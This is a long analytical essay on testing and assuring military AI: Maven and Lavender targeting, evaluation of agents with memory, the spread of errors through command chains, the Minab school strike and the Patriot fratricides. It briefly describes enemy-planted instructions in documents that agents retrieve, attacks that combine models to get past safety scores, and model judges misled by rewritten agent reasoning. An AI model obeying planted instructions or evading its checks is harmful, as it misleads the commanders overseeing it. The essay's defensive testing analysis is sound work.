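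The 2017 figure, which Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* took from Defense One, covered people, vehicles and types of building. Early models were hardly usable in Somalia, even though the figure sounds good for a first attempt. In Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson says that the software assessed every video frame separately, so its labels flickered on and off, and that it labeled far too many things. The analysts soon stopped using it. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warns more generally that technical measures of a system may not reflect how well it performs in operations.

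The drop from 70 percent to 30 percent is the most informative of the Maven figures. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, attributes it to people in the Philippines walking in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Nobody was trying to fool the software. A good record in Iran may therefore be weak evidence of how well the software would perform around Taiwan, where the ships, weather and coastline are different.

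*Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* summarizes Bloomberg's reporting, including the comparison with human analysts. The comparison is useful because it gives a human baseline, which the others lack, but it doesn't show whether an analyst using Maven does better than the analyst or Maven alone.

A single accuracy figure can also mislead. Suppose an area contains 10,000 vehicles, of which 50 are missile launchers. A model finds 40 of the launchers and wrongly flags about 100 of the other vehicles (1 percent). It classifies almost 99 percent of the vehicles correctly, but about seven in ten of its warnings are false and it misses a fifth of the launchers. A commander needs both of those error rates, and the published figures for Maven don't separate them.

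The figures are also old for such a fast-moving technology, so today's models are probably better. In November 2026, Paul Damchik, a senior technical adviser in Army intelligence, said that automated target recognition had "really earned its place". He was less impressed by automated intelligence analysis, which "doesn't exist today", according to Mitchell (2026), in *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today*. Neither judgment came with an accuracy figure.

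Lavender has the best-described check, although the Israeli military denies using AI to identify militants. Abraham (2024) investigated the system for +972 in *Lavender*. According to a passage reproduced by iSideWith, intelligence staff manually examined a random sample of several hundred targets about two weeks into the war in Gaza and found that Lavender was right about a person's affiliation with Hamas 90 percent of the time. The army then approved its widespread use, and officers no longer had to check why the machine had chosen someone.

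The sample was large enough for its purpose. If it contained 300 names, the margin of error would be about 3.4 percentage points. Among the 37,000 people whom Lavender reportedly marked, that implies between 2,400 and 5,000 with no such affiliation. The army knew from the sample roughly how many mistakes to expect, and it accepted them. Accepting them was a command decision about risk, and a larger sample would not have changed it much.

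The check also missed errors that happened later. Reviewers compared names with intelligence files, but Lavender located people through their phones. An officer quoted by Common Dreams said most of Lavender's mistakes occurred when a target had given the phone to a son, an older brother or a stranger, who would then be bombed at home. If so, the error rate of the strikes was probably higher than the 10 percent in the sample. The files may also have contained the same faulty intelligence that Lavender relied on, in which case the reviewers would have confirmed some of its errors.

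### Running the software silently

A force can also collect evidence in a war without letting the software influence the fighting. In silent parallel running, the software receives the same live data as the staff and records recommendations, which are hidden from the staff. Reviewers later compare these with the staff's decisions. Maven began in a somewhat similar way. In Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026), Manson says the team first ran its models over operations at forward bases without feeding them into those operations. The models made some spectacular mistakes, including identifying a cloud as a school bus.

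Silent running exposes the software to real sensors and a real enemy at full scale, and it can produce evidence quickly. At the Iran campaign's pace of about 340 targets a day, a force would reach 30,000 targeting decisions in about three months, though someone would still have to score them.

It can also help to estimate how many targets everybody missed, with a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose the staff find 80 launchers and the software finds 60, of which 48 are also on the staff's list. The software has then found 60 percent of the staff's launchers. If it found the same share of all launchers, there are 100 in total. The staff and the software together found 92, so eight are still hidden. This works only if the two searches are independent. Good camouflage fools both people and software, so the true number is probably higher.

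Forecasts are easier to check. *Raven Sentry* describes a system that used news, social media and other data to predict which areas of Afghanistan were at risk of insurgent attack. Reviewers can wait and see whether an attack takes place. Silent running gives a cleaner test of such a system than normal use does, because if commanders act on a warning and send troops, the insurgents may stay away, and a correct warning will look like a false alarm.

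Silent running can't show what would have happened if the staff had followed the software's recommendations. If it recommends moving an air defense battery north and the staff leave it where it is, nobody learns whether the move would have saved the supply depot or left the airfield exposed. The log shows the results of the software's recommendations only where the staff made the same decision, but the case for buying the software depends largely on the decisions where they differed.

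This gets worse as one decision leads to another. If the software and the staff agree on 90 percent of decisions, the chance that they agree on 13 in a row is only about 25 percent. By then, the software is usually advising on a battle that would have gone differently under its own plan. The enemy is also reacting to the staff's choices, and the staff are still searching for themselves, which they might stop doing if the software drew the boxes for them.

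A force could learn more by giving the software's recommendations to randomly chosen shifts or command posts and comparing their results with those of the rest. Even this would be difficult in a war, because the groups affect each other and the enemy responds to both. But it would test people using the software, which is what the force intends to field.

Staff also miss useful warnings when software runs silently. Manson describes American forces preparing to strike when Maven detected a farmer walking across the field. The software spotted him very quickly, while the people watching needed about 40 seconds, and the forces called off the strike in time. If the software had been running silently, its detection would have gone into a log. A force could reduce this risk by showing staff the warnings about civilians from the start and keeping only the target recommendations silent. This is safer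 than showing both, because a false warning about a civilian usually causes only a delay, while mistaking a truck for a launcher can get the people inside killed.

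## What can testing establish about AI agents that plan and remember?

An AI agent keeps notes on what it has seen and uses them in later decisions, so it can change between two tests even if nobody touches its software. It can also take different steps each time it does the same task. Testing such an agent is still useful, but the results mostly apply to a narrow job, under stated conditions and for a limited time.

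Richard and colleagues examine this problem for military command in their August 2026 paper. They screened 26 documents on testing AI and autonomous systems, mostly from American, British and NATO organizations, and extracted 240 practices. They counted an activity as a practice if the document said what testers examine, at what stage of a system's life and against what criterion. They then identified what the practices assume about the system under test, and whether an agent meets those assumptions. About a dozen interviews with people from military testing, procurement, AI evaluation and policy helped them interpret the results.

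They found their interviewees through personal contacts, and public documents describe formal procedures better than the know-how of people who run test ranges. More importantly, they did no experiments and inferred the problems from how agents work, so their paper can show where a test might mislead but not how often it does. Experiments on civilian agents provide some of the missing evidence, though none of those below took place in a military headquarters.

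### From the test to the field

An assurance case consists of claims about a system, the evidence for them, and the argument that connects the two. Suppose a headquarters claims that its planning agent recommends only moves that units can carry out. Its evidence is a May exercise in which 290 of 300 recommendations were feasible. In its argument, the headquarters has to explain why the May result applies to the agent that staff are using in a war in November.

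Richard and colleagues conclude that this argument is the weak part of the case for agents. Even if the claim is clear and the test fair, an agent tested in May may have different memories, sources and tools by November, and more runs in May would not help with that. The Department of War has promised to complete tests for Agent Network, but a force can complete every test it promised and still not know much about the system in the field.

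The Defense Department's office for developmental testing partly agrees. It calls fixed test configurations "a thing of the past" for AI systems and wants testing to continue after deployment. According to its undated guidance, it does not yet have a formally approved policy for this.

### Describing an agent in advance

Richard and colleagues identify eight assumptions behind ordinary testing. Seven are about the system, and the eighth is that a human can supervise it.

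Testers usually assume that they can specify a system's behavior well enough to sort it into classes and sample each one. Suppose an agent proposes to move a maintenance unit to another support area. It also proposes to reassign the unit screening the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. Both proposals reassign one unit, so a tester who puts them in the same class may check only the harmless one. The tester could add a class for screening units, but the list of classes grows quickly. With 40 units, ten tasks and 24 possible starting hours, there are 9,600 single moves and about 46 million pairs of moves.

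Testers also assume that they can list a system's inputs, which is harder when an agent chooses them itself. An agent that tracks ships for a naval task group chooses which radars, aircraft and allies to query based on what information it lacks. If testers jam a radar, the agent may query an aircraft instead. The result then depends on both the jamming and the aircraft's report, and testers can't easily separate their effects. The agent may also retrieve a document in which an enemy has planted instructions. Language models sometimes follow such instructions as if they came from the user, and checking the document's format won't reveal them.

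A third assumption is that a system's connections stay fixed. If a country joins a coalition and connects its own planning agent to the shared one, the tested list of connections is out of date. The new agent has its own rules of engagement, secrecy rules and chain of approval, and the earlier test can't show whether the combined system will send one ally's secrets to another.

### The same task, run again

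Statistical testing treats repeated trials as independent samples from a stable process. This is harder to justify for an agent because each step affects the next, and a small early difference can lead to a completely different plan. Two staffs could give the same planning agent the same problem and receive different plans without either staff making a mistake, which is fine if both plans are good.

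*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports on an agent using one of Anthropic's Sonnet models, which attempted 87 tasks five times each. It completed 24 tasks at least once, but only 12 every time. A tester could therefore honestly report a success rate of 28 percent (tasks completed at least once), 19 percent (the average over all runs) or 14 percent (tasks completed every time).

A steady average can hide this problem. In *AgentLens* (2026), researchers ran the same coding agent five times, and its overall score hardly changed, with a mean of 67.28 out of 100 and a standard deviation of 0.94. But the agent passed 16 of the 32 combinations of task and user in some runs and failed them in others. The researchers picked a mid-range model because they expected it to be unsteady, so the best models would probably do better.

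An agent's score on a single task can also vary widely between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense claim in one run and 0.10 in another. *ORAgentBench* (2026) found less variation on problems in operations research, the mathematics of allocating limited resources, which is closer to moving military units than office work is. Over three runs, the largest standard deviation in the scores it compared was 6.5 percentage points. This is encouraging, but those scores were averages over many tasks, so an agent could still have succeeded at a task in one run and failed it in another.

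Better models don't necessarily solve the problem. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, evaluated 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. One of their measures is the consistency of an agent's results:

*C* = the average over all tasks of (2*p* − 1)²

Here *p* is the share of runs in which the agent completes a given task. A task contributes 1 if the agent always completes it or always fails it, and 0 if the agent completes it in half the runs.

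Suppose two agents both succeed in 80 percent of their runs. Agent A always completes the same four-fifths of its tasks and always fails the rest, so its consistency is 1. Agent B completes each task 80 percent of the time, so its consistency is 0.36. Staff can learn which tasks not to give agent A, but they can't predict which of agent B's runs will fail. Agent B also has only a 33 percent chance of completing five tasks in a row. Consistency alone is not enough, because an agent that moves the screening unit at the wrong time in every run is also perfectly consistent.

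The remedy for an agent's inconsistent behavior depends on the cause. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) investigates three possible causes: randomness in the model and its surroundings, ambiguous instructions, and changes in the agent's plan from run to run. If an order to "support the main effort" produces a different plan each time, a clearer order may help more than a better model.

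### The memory changes, the version doesn't

Armed forces usually treat test evidence as current until somebody declares a change to the system. An agent with a memory can make that evidence obsolete without any such change. Richard and colleagues illustrate this with the ship-tracking agent, which passes its picture of the sea from one watch to the next. It also passes on inferences it drew from earlier observations, without marking which entries are observations and which are inferences.

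Suppose the navy tested version 4.2 of this agent with an empty memory. On Monday night, radar detects a small vessel, and the agent infers from its course that it is a fishing boat. The officer who takes over on Tuesday morning sees it displayed as a fishing boat. During the week, the agent adds notes that vessels on this course are usually fishing boats and that officers dismissed three alerts about them. By Friday, it no longer asks patrol aircraft to look at small vessels on that course. A copy of version 4.2 with an empty memory would have asked for an aircraft and raised an alert.

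Nobody has changed the model, the code or the settings, so the navy's records correctly show version 4.2 all week and nothing in them prompts a retest. Friday's officer may also trust the display too much, because it doesn't show that the identification of the fishing boat began as a guess. Wiping the memory every night would restore the agent the navy tested, but continuity between watches was a main reason to buy it.

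Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this kind of change experimentally in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*. They gave eight models 105 professional tasks, in fields such as healthcare and finance, that required the agent to choose settings for a software tool. They compared the choices agents made with no memories, with neutral memories, and with memories of a user's personal habits that were irrelevant to the task. For example, a user's habit of skimming novels is no reason for an agent to skip the full check before merging two large product catalogs.

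The irrelevant memories shifted 38 to 83 percent of the critical settings to a worse value, depending on the model, compared with 5 to 12 percent for neutral memories. These are worst-case rates, because the researchers had refined the scenarios to make the effect as large as possible. When they moved the memories to different scenarios, so that the wording no longer matched the task, the effect was 85 percent as large for Gemini 3.1 Pro but only 41 percent as large for GPT-5.4.

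An agent in a headquarters would have memories that look far more relevant to its decisions than somebody's reading habits. For example, it might remember that the last commander accepted light protection for supply convoys, and still apply that preference after a more cautious commander took over.

Agents may also remember facts that are no longer true. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) tested this by offering outdated values as wrong answers. With a small Qwen model, agents using four memory methods chose an outdated value in 61 to 66 percent of cases, and changing the model barely helped three of the four. In a headquarters, the outdated value could be a battalion's position before it moved yesterday.

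Undoing a change to an agent may not restore its earlier behavior. *Layered Mutability* (2026) describes an agent that accumulated 50 memories while working under an altered description of itself. After researchers restored the original description, the agent's answers differed from its original ones almost as much as they had under the altered description. The leftover memories may explain this, but almost any change in what a model reads can alter its wording, so the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

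*Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) found that upgrading an agent's model can change how the agent interprets its old notes. If the upgrade includes new search software, the agent may also retrieve different notes, even though nobody has edited them.

Upgrades may soon be frequent. In January 2026, the Department of War ordered its AI office to make the latest models available to users within 30 days of public release. The department's memo lists testing among the possible "blockers" and states that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth saying that such barriers now count as "operational risks".

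There is good reason to upgrade models often. A force that keeps an old model for a year may have excellent evidence about how it performs, but the model may make more mistakes than its replacement would. Slow testing can lead to deaths if the enemy upgrades faster. But a force that wants frequent upgrades also needs tests that it can repeat just as often.

### Shifting goals and parts that don't fit

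The sixth assumption is that the objective stays the same during a test. Suppose an agent recommends moving fuel from a northern brigade to a southern one. It may have responded correctly to new intelligence or misunderstood what the commander wants, and the recommendation looks the same either way. If testers score the agent only on how well it supports the north, they will mark a sensible change as a failure, but if they allow any change, they may mistake a serious misunderstanding for initiative.

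Logs can show which report came before an agent changed priorities, but someone who knows the commander's intent still has to judge the change. The agent's designers also need to decide how far it may change priorities by itself.

The last of the seven assumptions is that tests of the parts predict how the whole will behave. A planning agent might assign supply, strikes and reconnaissance to three subagents. Each returns a plan that would pass its own test. But the supply plan assumes that a brigade crosses the river at dawn, the strike plan assumes that it crosses at noon, and the reconnaissance plan covers a different bridge. The conflict appears only when the main agent combines the plans. In a human headquarters, the three staffs might have discovered it when they called each other.

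Richard and colleagues cite an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt in which attackers combined two models that seemed safe. Each model complied less than 3 percent of the time when attacked separately, but the combination produced unsafe output 43 percent of the time. Because the attackers chose the combination to produce unsafe output, the result is little evidence of how often ordinary teams of agents fail. But it shows that safety scores for individual models can be a poor guide to the safety of the combined system, even without counting errors that pass between agents.

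Testing the whole team of agents is also difficult because results vary between runs. Richard and colleagues cite a finding that seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents reported effects smaller than this variation. A buyer who compares two such designs on a few runs may choose the one that scored better by chance.

### What testers can still show

Richard and colleagues think public testing methods cannot support a broad claim such as "this agent helps commanders make good decisions". They are more hopeful about narrower claims, provided the methods mature. Callahan (2025), in *The Practical Role of 'Test and Evaluation' in Military AI*, is more optimistic but also wants forces to ask whether a specific system performs a specific task lawfully in a specific context. Callahan works for Scale AI, which develops AI evaluations and so has a commercial interest in more testing. The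 advice is still sensible, especially the proposal to test targeting software on thousands of ambiguous cases, such as identical pickup trucks used by both civilians and fighters.

Testers can support the claim that an agent works within a *bounded role*. Developers of driverless cars declare the roads, speeds and weather in which a car may drive itself, then test it on a sample of those conditions. A headquarters could similarly declare which units, region and data sources an agent may handle. This method is limited because an enemy, unlike the weather, may deliberately push the agent outside its declared conditions. An enemy who learns that an agent depends on two radio links, for example, has a good reason to jam both. Staff therefore need a way to notice when the agent has left its tested conditions.

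Testers can check an agent's steps as well as its answers. They record each source the agent consults and each tool it uses, then compare the record with rules, such as a requirement to read a unit's latest status before recommending a move. An agent that picks the right unit from a week-old report is right by luck, but it would still pass a test that scores only the answer.

Reviewing the steps takes a lot of expert time. A language model can do some of the work, but in the first benchmark to test such judges against expert labels, none did well on every type of task. In another experiment, rewriting agents' stated reasoning without changing their actions raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90 percent. Model judges are therefore more useful for finding suspicious runs than for approving an agent.

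*Hard limits* offer stronger guarantees. A separate program checks every proposed action against written rules before the action takes effect. It might block any move of an air defense unit unless the commander has approved it. Engineers can test this small program thoroughly, or prove that it follows its rules, without predicting what the agent will propose.

However, the rules have to be precise. A program can enforce "do not move these six units", but not "do not endanger the main attack". It also can't correct errors in its data.

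Finally, testers can report *measured variation between runs* by repeating each task with the same model, settings, tools and starting memory. A handful of runs is not enough, because an agent that completes a task 90 percent of the time has a 59 percent chance of passing five runs in a row, but only a 12 percent chance of passing 20. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) used 52 runs for each combination it compared, all on one task.

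Running one task many times reveals a lot about that task and nothing about the others, so testers with a fixed budget have to choose between more runs per task and more tasks. The results also apply only to the starting memories tested. Testers should include memories from several weeks of realistic work, because an agent's memory is empty only on its first day of use.

### An assurance case for moving units

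Suppose a division headquarters wants an agent that tracks its units and recommends where to move them. The example below uses illustrative numbers to show what a usable assurance case could look like.

The division claims that for the next 30 days, in its present area, the agent can recommend moves for 40 transport, maintenance and engineer units, using six named data feeds. It also claims that at least 95 percent of the recommendations will be sound, meaning that they are based on current reports and the units can carry them out. A separate program will block any recommendation to move a combat unit. The claim doesn't apply when fewer than four feeds are working, and the division doesn't claim that the agent finds the best possible move.

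The division then introduces the agent in stages:

| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Work only inside the simulator | 200 situations with 20 runs each, using empty and well-filled memories. The program blocks every attempt to move a combat unit. |
| Silent running | Log recommendations that staff can't see | Experts review 300 recommendations and find no more than eight unsound. |
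| Limited use | Advise one shift on maintenance units | Staff check every recommendation against the original reports, and the 95 percent claim still holds. They also practice working without the agent. |
| Full role | Advise all shifts on all 40 units | Experts review a random sample every week. |

The limit of eight comes from the 95 percent claim. If 5 percent of the agent's recommendations were unsound, the chance of finding eight or fewer unsound ones among 300 would be less than 5 percent. The reviewers should take each recommendation from a different situation to keep the results as independent as possible.

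A bad result at any stage is a reason to stop, while a good one justifies only the next stage.

Several events should trigger a retest:

- The division installs a new model, new search software or a new memory format.
- It adds a data feed, a tool or a type of unit.
- The commander changes the objective or the acceptable risk.
- The agent contributes to a serious error, or staff find planted information in its memory.
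- Its recommendations drift away from those of the agent that the division tested.

Richard and colleagues suggest detecting drift by keeping a frozen copy of the tested system and giving it a sample of the live inputs. Suppose two frozen copies disagree on 10 percent of situations because of ordinary variation between runs. In a daily sample of 50 situations, the live agent and the frozen copy would disagree on an average of five even without drift. If staff investigate whenever they disagree on 12 or more, ordinary variation will cause a false alarm about once every ten months. If the live agent's memory raises the rate of disagreement to 20 percent, there is a 90 percent chance of an alarm within a week. But a rise to 12 percent would take more than two months to cause an alarm, on average.

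An alarm can go off when nothing is wrong. For example, the live agent may have remembered that a bridge is down, while the frozen copy keeps sending trucks across it. Engineers can investigate by removing memories one at a time and rerunning the situation to see which one changed the recommendation. This is much easier if the agent recorded where each memory came from, but Richard and colleagues say such records are rare in practice.

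The evidence expires after 30 days, or earlier if one of the triggers occurs. The agent then goes back to silent running until it passes again. If this happens during a battle and the commander decides that losing the agent is more dangerous than keeping it, the commander can sign a short extension that records the reason and a new expiry date.

Retesting need not take long. The simulation stage has 4,000 runs. If each takes five minutes and the division can do 20 at once, the stage takes about 17 hours. Reviewing 300 recommendations at ten minutes each takes 50 hours of expert time, which four people could finish in two working days. A division with its tests ready could therefore meet the Pentagon's 30-day target for new models and still have fresh evidence, although it would also need time for silent running. Testing within 30 days is much harder if the division has made a broad claim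 or starts designing the tests only when the new model arrives.

Not every change needs a full retest. Richard and colleagues suggest approving a plan for a limited range of changes in advance, as medical regulators do. Under such a plan, the division might allow new map colors without a retest, but not a new model.

Somebody also has to take responsibility for the risk that remains, including tricks that nobody simulated and drift too small to cause an alarm. Richard and colleagues want forces to assign this responsibility explicitly. The division commander seems the best choice because, unlike the company or the testers, the commander can weigh the risk against the needs of the battle. The commander should sign a short list of the known gaps, and any successor should sign it again before using the agent. Since a commander who depends on the agent may be slow to give it up, the duty officer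 should be able to switch it off without asking permission.

Switching it off is the easy part. Staff then have to take over in the middle of an operation:

1. The duty officer cancels all recommendations that nobody has approved and lists the moves already under way.
2. Staff call the units involved to confirm where they are, because some positions on the display may be the agent's own inferences.
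3. They continue from a simple status board, which they have kept up to date by hand for the most important units.
4. Engineers save a copy of the agent's memory for the investigation. They then rebuild the memory from the original reports.

The last step requires a log of reports that neither the agent nor its users can alter. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes regularly checking an agent's memory against such a record. These checks could also catch some errors before anyone has to switch the agent off.

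The division should practice the whole procedure without warning and time it. If staff need three hours to find out where their units are, and the division can safely wait only one, the agent isn't ready for its full role. If software lets 20 people at a headquarters do work that once took 2,000, those 20 can't do it all by hand. The headquarters has to decide beforehand which moves it will still make without the software, such as those that deliver ammunition and evacuate the wounded.

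## How does one error spread through a command structure?

An error spreads when other people and programs build on it before anyone corrects it. Armies with paper maps had this problem too, but staff caught some of the mistakes when they copied reports by hand and argued about them on the phone. Software can now show every headquarters the same picture of the battlefield and draft the next report from it within seconds. Errors in that picture spread just as quickly, and several checks on a target may all rely on the same faulty record.

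### From one truck to a theater plan

Suppose a drone films a fuel truck under a camouflage net. Three hours later, the theater command, which runs operations across a region, changes its plan because of that truck.

| Time | Who handles the information | What they pass on |
|---|---|---|
| 06:00 | Software that recognizes objects in the video | "Missile launcher, 60 percent" |
| 06:01 | The shared map | A launcher symbol, without the percentage |
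| 06:15 | Two brigades that read the map | A report from each that a launcher threatens its supply road |
| 06:40 | A division's reporting agent | "Two units report launchers" |
| 07:30 | A corps's planning agent | "An enemy missile unit is moving north" |
| 09:00 | The theater staff | A plan that sends an air defense battery and six more drones north |

Everyone here acts reasonably on the information they received. But both brigades read the same symbol, so one misidentified truck leads to two reports. The map also left out the 60 percent figure, which was the only sign that the identification was uncertain. Shared maps are still worth having, because units with different maps can end up shooting at each other.

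The corps's agent then passes on an inference as a fact, as the ship-tracking agent did with its fishing boat. The corps's agent had only reports of launchers near two roads, and nobody had seen anything move.

Richard and colleagues write that an error gains authority from each agent that relays it. Suppose the staff initially see a 10 percent chance of a launcher in the area, or odds of 1 to 9. If a sighting is five times as likely when a launcher is there as when it isn't, each independent sighting multiplies the odds by five. One sighting raises the chance to 36 percent, and three raise it to 93 percent. If a map symbol and two brigade reports all come from one sighting, an officer who counts them as three will be 93 percent sure of a launcher when the evidence supports only 36 percent.

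Language models can make the same mistake. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes how agents can reach consensus on a false claim by repeating it and treating each other's agreement as evidence for it.

In a traditional headquarters, a division intelligence officer might have called both brigades and learned that they were reading the same map. Richard and colleagues point out that when an agent takes over this coordination, the checking done in those conversations is lost too. Such calls were probably never in anyone's job description, so they are easy to automate away by accident.

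The theater's plan also produces new evidence that seems to confirm the error. Suppose the six extra drones film 500 vehicles in the north, none of them launchers, and the software mistakes 1 percent of them for launchers. The drones will report five more launchers. They would have reported about five in the south as well if they had been sent there.

Stored reports can also spread an error. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that save unverified claims and later reuse them as premises. If the corps's agent files its assessment in a database that the division's agent searches, the division may cite that assessment the next day as a separate source.

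Suppose an analyst recognizes the truck at 08:00 and deletes the symbol. The theater plan is still an hour away, but the planners are working from the corps's assessment, which hasn't changed. Somebody would have to find and correct every document that relied on the symbol. Richard and colleagues write that current agent systems often struggle to do this once information has spread to other agents and sessions, and that the damage accumulates until every copy is corrected.

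### When three checks amount to one

A common-cause error defeats several checks at once because the checks share a source. Suppose 1 percent of the entries in a target database are wrong, and three reviewers check each target before a strike. Each reviewer misses 20 percent of the wrong entries. These rates are illustrative.

| How the checks work | Wrong targets that get through | Out of 13,000 targets |
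|---|---|---|
| Each reviewer uses separate evidence | 0.01 × 0.2³, or 1 in 12,500 | About 1 |
| Two reviewers only confirm that the first one approved | 0.01 × 0.2, or 1 in 500 | 26 |
| All three look the target up in the faulty database | 0.01, or 1 in 100 | 130 |

The paperwork could look the same in all three cases, with three signatures on every target, so a force that counts signatures can underestimate its errors by a factor of more than 100.

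Most real systems are probably somewhere in between. Let *e* be the share of wrong entries, *c* the share of those that no reviewer can detect because the fault lies in a common source, *m* the chance that a reviewer misses any other wrong entry, and *k* the number of reviewers. The share of all targets that are wrong and get through is then:

*e* × [*c* + (1 − *c*) × *m*ᵏ]

If *c* is only 5 percent and the other rates stay the same, about 7.5 wrong targets out of 13,000 get through. Adding a fourth reviewer reduces this to 6.7. Keeping three reviewers but adding a new source of evidence that halves *c* reduces it to 4.3. One recent photograph may therefore do much more to stop wrong targets than another reviewer would.

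The common source can also be a model. Richard and colleagues cite a warning that groups of agents built on one or two underlying models can fail together for the same reason, which testing any single agent won't reveal. Two allied headquarters could buy their planning software from different companies and still depend on the same model.

### The school in Minab

On the morning of February 28, 2026, the first day of the American campaign against Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Most of the dead were children. Sources give different totals:

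- A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).
- Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165.
- Iranian state media put the number at 168 in PressTV's *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026).
- Klare gives a figure of over 170.
- Iran's ambassador to the United Nations said at least 175, as quoted in The Independent's *Old intelligence and AI?* (2026).
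- About 180 people died according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026).

A preliminary Pentagon investigation found the United States at fault and suggested that planners might have relied on old information about the site. Two unnamed sources, one of them an American official, told The Washington Post (2026) that the United States was responsible, and the Post reported that the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list.

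*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how this could happen, based on interviews with former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. The school stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound, which was probably on a target list that the United States had built up over decades. Satellite images showed that someone had since added new walls and a separate entrance. The school appeared in Iranian business listings, but analysts either missed such public information or failed to add it to the targeting database.

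American procedure includes several chances to catch such an error. Military lawyers examine the list, and reviewers normally recheck each target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new images in detail. Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone had asked for this in Minab, but reviewers who saw only current images and an old record had little reason to do so. On this account, the checks had a common-cause error much like the one in the model.

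The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, adds that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school. It also describes flaws in MIDB and MARS, two databases overseen by the Defense Intelligence Agency, and a delayed transition between them. If the note existed, someone in the American military had already found the problem, but the correction never reached the people planning the strike.

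The role of Maven is less clear:

| Claim | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| The Pentagon used Maven to identify priority targets in Iran | Senior officials said so, according to Klare |
| The United States hit the school | A preliminary Pentagon finding, known through unnamed officials |
| The target record was outdated | The press reports it as the possible or probable cause |
| Maven recommended the school site | Bloomberg reported it, according to EconoTimes, but no published inquiry confirms it |
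| People made the error, not AI | Albergotti's sources said so in March |
| A person made the final decision | Retired general David Petraeus believes so, but no published inquiry confirms it |

People and software could both have contributed. Analysts may have left an old entry in the database, Maven may have recommended it, and an officer may have approved it. Software can work as designed and still rank a school near the top of a list if the database labels the school a military compound.

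Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this error, since a closer look at the satellite images or an internet search could have prevented it. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts hope for something similar and suggest automatically comparing targets with services such as Google Maps and sending anomalies to a person. This is a good idea because the map is a separate source. But nobody is known to have run such a check in Minab, so the proposal doesn't show that the existing software made the strike less likely.

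Shabibi (2026) argues in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that there is no evidence that Maven has reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, and the public record supports this. The rise in deaths is weaker evidence that Maven made targeting less accurate, because a force that strikes more targets can kill more civilians even at the same error rate.

The investigation has moved slowly. The Pentagon assigned it to a general from outside CENTCOM, which had run the campaign. According to Egypt Independent, lawmakers say the general submitted a first version in April and CENTCOM has held on to it since. If so, this largely defeats the purpose of choosing an outsider. CENTCOM's commander told Congress in May that the investigation was "coming to an end". In early July, Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had still not directly accepted blame,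 although the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit. Lawmakers publicly demanded the findings on July 13 (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). As of October 23, the report was unpublished and the role of AI was unresolved.

The delay matters beyond Minab because other entries of the same age may have the same fault, and the people who maintain the list need to know which step failed before they can look for them. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions, and calls for reform on those grounds.

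### The Patriot shootdowns

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot air defense batteries shot down two allied aircraft. In the first case, the battery had too little access to the shared picture of the airspace.

On March 23, a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The British board of inquiry found that the battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The classification rules were very broad because they covered such missiles worldwide, not just the ones Iraq might have. The aircraft also did not answer the battery's electronic identification request, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. The crew had about a minute to decide and fired in what they believed was self-defense.

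The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only through a neighboring battery. They also could not see the full air picture, which might have shown them a friendly aircraft returning home. Their isolation protected them from other people's errors but also made it harder to catch their own computer's.

The next day, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to the jet, but nobody was hurt. On April 2, Patriot missiles shot down a U.S. Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. American investigators concluded that the operators had mistaken the jet for a ballistic missile.

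In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and found that the system ran largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust the software. This made sense for a heavy missile attack, but the batteries in Iraq engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been false.

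The board also noted that exercises had repeatedly revealed the problems with electronic identification, but nobody had fixed them.

In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 over the Red Sea that belonged to the aircraft carrier it was escorting. Both crew members ejected and survived. The Navy's investigation found that the cruiser's crew had mistaken the jet for an incoming missile and that the cruiser's identification equipment had not worked properly.

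### How errors spread among AI agents

A human crew that makes a mistake can at least be questioned afterwards. In a team of AI agents, Richard and colleagues describe four pathways by which the whole can fail even though every agent passed its own test:

- *Emergence.* The team does something that nobody can trace to a single agent. For example, two agents might send the same trucks back and forth all night, each reasonably reacting to the other's last move.
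- *Joint inconsistency.* Plans that are sound separately contradict each other, as the three subagents' plans for the river crossing did.
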